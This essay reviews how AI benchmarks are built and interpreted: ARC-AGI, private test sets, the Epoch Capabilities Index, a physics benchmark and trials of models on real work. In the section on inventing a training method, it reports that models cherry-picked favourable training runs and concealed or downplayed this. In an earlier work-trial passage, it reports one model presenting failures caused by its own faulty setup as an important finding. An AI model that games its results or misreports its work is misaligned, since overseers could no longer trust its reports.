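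Chollet has suggested a different sign of general intelligence, which is that people can no longer create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Each version of ARC is an attempt to find such tasks, and a model that beats it removes one example. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo's objection to CAPTCHAs applies to ARC to some extent, since its designers choose tasks partly because current AI fails them. The objection is weaker against ARC because its designers started from a theory of what they wanted to measure, but the choice of tasks still affects how to interpret a low score. In March 2026, models scored under 1% on games designed to be difficult for them, under a scoring rule that squares inefficiency. By July, retaining a model's reasoning was alone enough to multiply its score by about five. The early scores probably made models look further from human performance than they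 were.

The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will require models to invent new ideas instead of only applying known ones. The foundation thinks AI's recent mathematical work, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, shows the abilities needed for ARC-AGI-3, such as choosing goals and planning.

### Other defences and their costs

Most benchmark makers can't afford to set up their own game studio, as the foundation did. The cheapest defence is to generate questions by computer. Changing the names and numbers in a word problem takes almost no effort and makes stored answers useless. But developers can still run the same generator, or write a similar one, and train on the results. Any mistake in a generator's design is also repeated in its questions, as happened with RAVEN. Keeping the generator secret helps only if developers can't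 guess what it produces, and ARC-AGI-1 shows that a few hundred public examples may be enough to make good imitations.

Private questions protect against leaked answers and make it harder to tune a model to the test. Artificial Analysis's index has given private questions 45% of the total weight since its revisions in September 2026. If a developer's tuning adds 10 points on the public questions and nothing on the private ones, the index rises by 5.5 points instead of 10.

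The main drawback of keeping questions private is that outsiders can't check them. OpenAI found the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified because it could read them, but anyone reading a private benchmark's results has to trust whoever holds the questions. Testing a commercial model also means sending the questions to its developer, which carries some risk of a leak. ARC-AGI-3 therefore has 55 "semi-private" games for commercial models and 55 fully private ones for contest entries that run offline, so the leading commercial models are never tested on the most secure games.

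Even when a test set is kept secret, each score reveals some information about the puzzles. In the 2025 contest on ARC-AGI-2, 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries, or about ten each. If a team submitted ten equally good entries that each solve 24% of puzzles on average, the best would score about 30% on a set of 120 puzzles by luck. The foundation dealt with this by using one set of puzzles for the running leaderboard and another for the final result, which doubles the number of puzzles that someone has to write and test.

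Replacing the questions regularly limits how long leaks or practice can help, but good questions are expensive to make. The foundation kept about a third of its candidate games. Fees for the 486 participants would total at least $56,000, even if each came only once. Testing a single model can cost tens of thousands of dollars more.

New questions also make scores hard to compare with old ones. Nobody can tell from 91% on ARC-AGI-2 and 70% on ARC-AGI-3 whether AI has improved, because the tests and scoring rules are different. Psychologists handle this by giving some people both the old and the new test, as they did for the WAIS-5. Benchmark makers can do the same by running older models on each new version, if their developers still offer them.

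## Do high scores carry over to tasks outside the test?

Language models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, which is the best statistical evidence that scores reflect something general. Results outside the benchmarks are more mixed. In 2026, AI systems proved famous conjectures and solved research calculations whose answers nobody had published. That year, the research group Epoch AI also gave leading models some of its staff's work, and no model did it well enough to replace an employee.

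### A general factor among models

Researchers can look for a general factor among models as psychologists do among people, by analyzing the correlations between scores. A benchmark's loading is its correlation with the factor. If two benchmarks have only the factor in common, the correlation between them equals the product of their loadings.

Suppose that across many models, mathematics and science scores correlate at 0.72, mathematics and programming at 0.63, and science and programming at 0.56. A single factor with loadings of 0.9 for mathematics, 0.8 for science and 0.7 for programming reproduces all three correlations, since each is the product of two loadings (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, for example). Squaring a loading gives the share of the variation in that benchmark that the factor accounts for, which is 81% for mathematics, 64% for science and 49% for programming.

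Three loadings can easily reproduce three correlations, so this example would prove little. With 38 benchmarks, 38 loadings have to reproduce 703 correlations, which they can do only if a single factor dominates.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The calculation above works best when every model has taken every benchmark, which rarely happens. Old benchmarks become too easy for new models, and new benchmarks are too hard for old models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by estimating the capability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks together. Their formula is

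score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that depends on how much the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. This is the Rasch model from the first section with whole benchmarks in place of single questions, plus the slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

This invented example has three models and two benchmarks. Both benchmarks have a slope of 1, and the easy one has a difficulty of 0.

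| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 73% | | 1 |
| Birch | 88% | 50% | 2 |
| Cedar | | 73% | 3 |

Birch scored 88% on the easy benchmark, which puts its capability at 2. It scored 50% on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty must also be 2. Cedar scored 73% on the hard benchmark, which puts its capability at 3, two units above Ash, even though Ash and Cedar never took the same test.

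Ho and colleagues estimated each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They included only models with scores on at least four benchmarks, and chose the estimates that brought the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. The estimated capability was 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5.

Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It estimates the same quantities with a Bayesian method, which also shows how uncertain they are, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. On the ECI scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, according to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. An ECI value corresponds to a different score on each benchmark. For example, one version of GPT-5 mini has an ECI of about 142, and it scored 78% on a mock AIME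 contest but 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder set of mathematics problems.

Ho and colleagues' formula, which uses a single number for each model, predicts benchmark scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounted for an average of 81% of the variation.

Ho and colleagues also checked the index against the "time horizon" measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. They used about 60% of the models to work out how capability relates to the logarithm of the time horizon, then predicted the time horizons of the rest. The predictions accounted for 85% of the variation, compared with 75% for predictions from GPQA alone and a median of 62% across the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. By their formula, GPT-5's time horizon is about 48 times as long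 as GPT-4's.

This is good evidence of predictive validity, because the index uses no information about how long tasks take people. But METR's tasks are also a benchmark, so the result shows that one set of tests can predict results on another, not how well the index predicts performance at work.

### Other reasons why scores might correlate

Benchmark scores may correlate because larger models tend to do better at almost everything, just as children's vocabulary correlates with their shoe size because both grow with age. A general factor from a mixed group of models may therefore measure little more than size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found a dominant factor of this kind in a large set of benchmark results.

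A calculation shows how much difference size could make. Suppose that mathematics and programming scores each correlate at 0.9 with the logarithm of model size, and at 0.85 with each other. Among models of the same size, the correlation between the two would be

(0.85 − 0.9²) / (1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.21

so knowing that one of these models is good at mathematics would say little about its programming.

Scores can be accurate even if they rise with model size. Larger models may do better at everything because they are more capable, just as older children know more words. A factor that tracks size can still predict what a model will be able to do, but it is weaker evidence that a single ability underlies both mathematics and programming.

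Shared training data could have a similar effect. Developers train their models on much of the same public text. A company that adds many textbooks or exam questions will probably raise its model's scores on many benchmarks. Some of that gain comes from knowledge and some from familiarity with exam formats, like the newer models' skill at choosing a letter from A to D.

The most worrying explanation is that developers tune their models to many benchmarks at once. As the earlier arithmetic showed, averaging more tests does not remove a gain that they all share. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes a related criticism of the ECI, which it describes as measuring a tendency to score highly across benchmarks, when benchmarks and models are not independent of each other. For example, the ECI and METR's time horizons both appeared to accelerate in 2024, and the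 essay suggests that both might share a measurement artefact. If so, their close agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The essay also says that, as with IQ, equal steps on the ECI need not be equal steps in ability.

Kearns tried to separate capability from some of these distortions by combining psychologists' factor models, which allow for measurement error, with computer scientists' scaling laws, which use model size to predict performance. Factor models leave out size. Because scaling laws leave out measurement error, quirks of particular benchmarks can end up in their estimates of capability. In Kearns's combined model, size influences a set of capabilities, which in turn influence the scores, with some error in each score.

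Kearns fitted the models to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public collection of benchmark scores. The combined model fitted better than the factor model after allowing for complexity, and the dominant factor that tracked size disappeared. The combined model also predicted scores on benchmarks it had not been fitted to more accurately than the scaling-law method did.

This method is an improvement, but it accounts for model size better than for tuning. If questions leaked from one benchmark, the method can treat the extra points as error because they don't appear on the other benchmarks. If a developer's practice material raised every score by a similar amount, the gain would probably still look like capability. The method also requires each model's size, which companies rarely disclose for their best models.

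### Where one number is not enough

Ho and colleagues looked for benchmarks on which models scored higher or lower than their overall capability predicted. On SWE-bench Verified, the software benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues called this weak evidence that Anthropic had concentrated more on code and Google DeepMind more on images.

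Epoch AI now publishes separate scores for some subjects. According to its *Domain-specific ECI*, it keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index, then re-estimates a model's capability using only its results in one subject, such as mathematics. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, it led the general index with 166, two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. It scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, three points behind Fable 5.1, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

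Someone who used the general index to choose a model for programming might therefore have picked the weaker one. But gaps of two or three points are not very reliable. By late October, Astra's general score had changed to 169 and Fable 5.1's to 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

### Problems with no stored answer

In 2026 AI systems solved several famous open problems in mathematics, which is strong evidence that models do more than retrieve answers, since these problems had no answer to retrieve. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) lists the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the standard equations for fluid flow can break down, and a long-standing conjecture about percolation, the study of how connected clusters form at random. Some of the people who prompted the systems had no formal expertise in mathematics. In November, Claude and Levent Alpoge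 proved the Riemann hypothesis, as Zvi reports in *AI #196*. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

These results establish that AI systems can do original mathematics of the highest difficulty, because luck can't produce a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis the way it can raise a multiple-choice score. They are weaker evidence of how often the systems succeed, because people hear about the problems that AI solved but not about all those it tried. They also don't show what a typical user would get from the same model on an ordinary task.

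Chandra and colleagues report a success rate in their own study. They asked specialists in theoretical physics for problems related to current research, with answers that were easy to check, hard to guess and impossible to look up. Many contributors took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed it enough to require a new answer. A world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, and a physicist from a neighboring field would need much longer.

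One of the 50 problems asks for the "Page time" of a certain kind of four-dimensional black hole. A published paper had done a similar calculation in five dimensions. The solver has to adapt the paper's equations, write a program to solve them, and handle the points where ordinary numerical methods fail. One of the paper's authors took about a day to do this.

Five models attempted all 50 problems twice, once with web search and once without. They could write and run programs both times, and nobody gave them hints.

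| Model | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems in a run that cost $116, or about $2.30 per problem. It failed only one, which no model solved. That problem involves some wordplay and requires finding an equation for a given curve. Astra at first seemed to fail several others, but the experts then found errors in their own solutions.

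The results without web search show that memory helped, since many of the problems depend on formulas from the research literature and the best models evidently knew them. But on the Page time problem, Gemini and GLM used the five-dimensional formulas without adapting them and got the wrong answer. The high scorers had to apply what they remembered to a problem it did not already answer, as physicists do.

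Chandra and colleagues could not rule out a leak, because some of the experts had used AI tools on their solutions. They also ran each model only once under each condition, and a score of 49 out of 50 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 90% to nearly 100%. Even about 90% would be remarkable for calculations across so many specialised fields.

A video game and its sequel provide a small test of whether skill carries over. GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs of Slay the Spire, a strategy card game, at the basic difficulty. The game is nearly ten years old, and models' training data includes a lot of writing about it. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch therefore also tried the sequel, which came out in 2026. At the hardest setting, Astra won 17% of its runs of the original and 35% of its runs of the sequel, while the best human players win an estimated 85% and 95%. The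 sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the higher win rate doesn't mean that Astra plays the new game better, but its skill evidently did not depend entirely on advice about the old one.

### Trials on real work

For a trial in October 2026, Epoch chose 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. It gave six models roughly the information a new employee would get, along with a workspace and a Google account. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help. Epoch scored the results against a list of requirements for human work.

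*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. On every task, Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for changes. In one task, Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. In another, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics to learn from but produced a chart cluttered with far too much information.

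Six newer models also failed to meet the standard for employees when Epoch tested them in November (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). They included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which are tied for the highest ECI score.

A model that scores 65% on a test may still be far from able to do the job. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model has a 65% chance of meeting each one independently. It will meet all ten only about 1% of the time. At 95% per requirement, it will succeed about 60% of the time. A model that improves steadily on individual requirements could therefore produce almost no usable work for a long time before its output rises quickly.

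GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, is even harder. It has 206 tasks in 11 fields, such as chip design, law, finance and biology, which the firm prepared with 14 specialist suppliers. The best model scored 12% when the benchmark came out on November 1. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that by late that month GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 16.4%.

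The Remote Labor Index uses 240 real freelance projects, including architectural drawings, animations and web applications. Human evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with a paid professional's. When the index began, the best AI agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a score of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, about twice that of Claude Opus 4.8 and six times the original best score. A client would still find most of the work unacceptable.

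Astra only tied with GPT-5.6 Sol on Artificial Analysis's general index, but it beat Sol on AA-Briefcase, a test of long office tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that Astra led by about 90 points in chess-style ratings, which corresponds to winning about 63% of comparisons. Astra's analysis was better than Sol's, but its presentation was worse. An average of many benchmarks can therefore miss an improvement on work tasks as well as exaggerate one.

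OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete its researchers' actual tasks without human help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The rate also varied widely with the type of work. It was 79% for monitoring the training of a model and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. These are a company's estimates of its own products, but its decision to publish the 25% figure suggests that it wasn't only trying to impress.

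### Inventing a training method

Epoch tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 could do AI research by asking them to invent a method for improving a language model after its initial training. A recent paper had described such a method, called SDPO, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, but neither Sol nor Fable 5 had seen it. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access.

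*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading. The method made training much slower, and at equal training times it achieved only 15%. Sol seems to have copied older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Fable 5 and Sol both made the results of their own experiments look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and choosing the versions that happened to score best. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention its repeats at all.

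Epoch also tried GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which had memorized details of the SDPO method, probably because the paper was in their training data. Neither could fully implement it. Astra rebuilt part of the method and got the highest score, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 gave up after several failed experiments.

One method is a small sample, and Epoch chose a paper whose idea had worked. Many human researchers with the same budget would probably not have matched it either. But the test shows that neither model could be trusted to report its own results accurately, and its results are consistent with a study described by R&D World, in which agents with budgets of $3,000 spent six days on open-ended research. The agents could review literature, write code and run experiments, but they kept pursuing weak hypotheses, and reviewers rejected their papers.

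### Why models can do both

A well-defined problem gives a model a lot of help. One of the physics problems specifies the mass of a particle, the properties of the material it passes through, and the units for the answer. Chandra and colleagues point out that a physicist reaches a calculation like this only late in a project, after building a theory, choosing a question and turning it into something calculable. Experts had already done all of this for the models and made sure that the problem could be solved.

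Epoch's tasks left more of this work to the models. Someone who designs a chart for Epoch has to decide what readers need to see, what to leave out, and how to infer the house style from past examples. Hong and colleagues found that models generally did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at those that required judgment or picking up a pattern from examples. Chandra and colleagues had a similar impression in physics. In their experience, when a problem turns out to be too hard, current agents are poor at replacing it with an easier one that is still interesting, though the researchers say they can't quantify this.

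Checking is easier on well-defined problems too. A proof in Lean either passes or fails, so a model can try an idea, find the mistake and try again. Developers can also use automatic checks to train models on huge numbers of problems. No comparable check shows a model that its chart is cluttered or that its experiment has a faulty setting. Astra's pilot experiment went wrong in this way. A missing answer can be a fault in the set-up or a fact about the models, and only someone who understood the experiment's purpose would know to check.

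The difference between defined and open-ended tasks does not explain every failure. Epoch told Sol and Fable 5 exactly which measures to improve, and they still failed to invent a good training method. A more plausible explanation is that training experiments give slow and noisy feedback. A model can test thousands of proof steps for almost nothing, but each training run costs money and may look successful by chance. A general lack of originality can't be the reason, because mathematicians' open problems also require new ideas.

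### How much do poor results at work count against benchmarks?

Astra's bad experiment does not make its physics answers wrong. If a benchmark is meant only to measure physics calculations, results from graphic design are irrelevant to it. The work trials are much stronger evidence against the view that a high average across benchmarks is a sign that a model is ready to do a whole job. Epoch AI had concluded in February 2026 that even benchmarks of economically valuable tasks were too self-contained to indicate full automation, though it expected progress on them to correlate with economic usefulness.

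Rankings seem to carry over better than absolute levels. The two models at the top of the ECI in November were also first and second on GDPx, but they failed more than 80% of it by the main score. In Epoch's October trial, models whose weights anyone can download struggled even on well-defined tasks, and the two models of this kind in the physics study also did worst there. One would expect this if the index captures something general but gives little information about how much of it a job requires.

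There are exceptions. GLM 5.3 solved fewer than half as many physics problems as Astra when both could search the web. But Artificial Analysis reports that GLM 5.3 scored 62% on a benchmark of business workflows, only seven points behind Astra and two points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored only 1.25% on the Remote Labor Index, less than much older systems.

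A model can also be useful at work without being able to replace anyone. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment that randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to make the same training program run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. The trial was small and the task had an easily measured result, but random assignment makes it better evidence of a practical benefit than a comparison of scores.

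The work trials are themselves tests, and their scores depend on design choices. The models Epoch tested could not ask a colleague a question or revise their work after comments, as a new employee normally would. Epoch used only 11 tasks, so a different selection could easily change the average. On GDPx, Astra and Fable lost points in cybersecurity, biology and alignment because safety systems sometimes blocked the work. The legal and financial tasks normally gave no credit for partly correct work. Kan and colleagues also publish a ranking that leaves out cybersecurity, biology and alignment and gives partial credit, and they think either ranking is defensible.

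Grading is another difficulty. The Remote Labor Index tried replacing its human evaluators with AI, but The Decoder reports that the AI evaluator's score for GPT-5.5 was almost three times too high. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a building, but the 3D model was faulty, and an evaluator had to open it in the right software to notice. The AI evaluator ranked the AI models correctly, but its scores would have badly misled readers about how much work clients would accept.

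The choice of which tasks to keep may matter most. Chandra and colleagues kept physics problems that AI could solve because they wanted a representative set. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from its trial because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. These opposite choices explain part of the contrast between 49 out of 50 in physics and no acceptable work in Epoch's trial.
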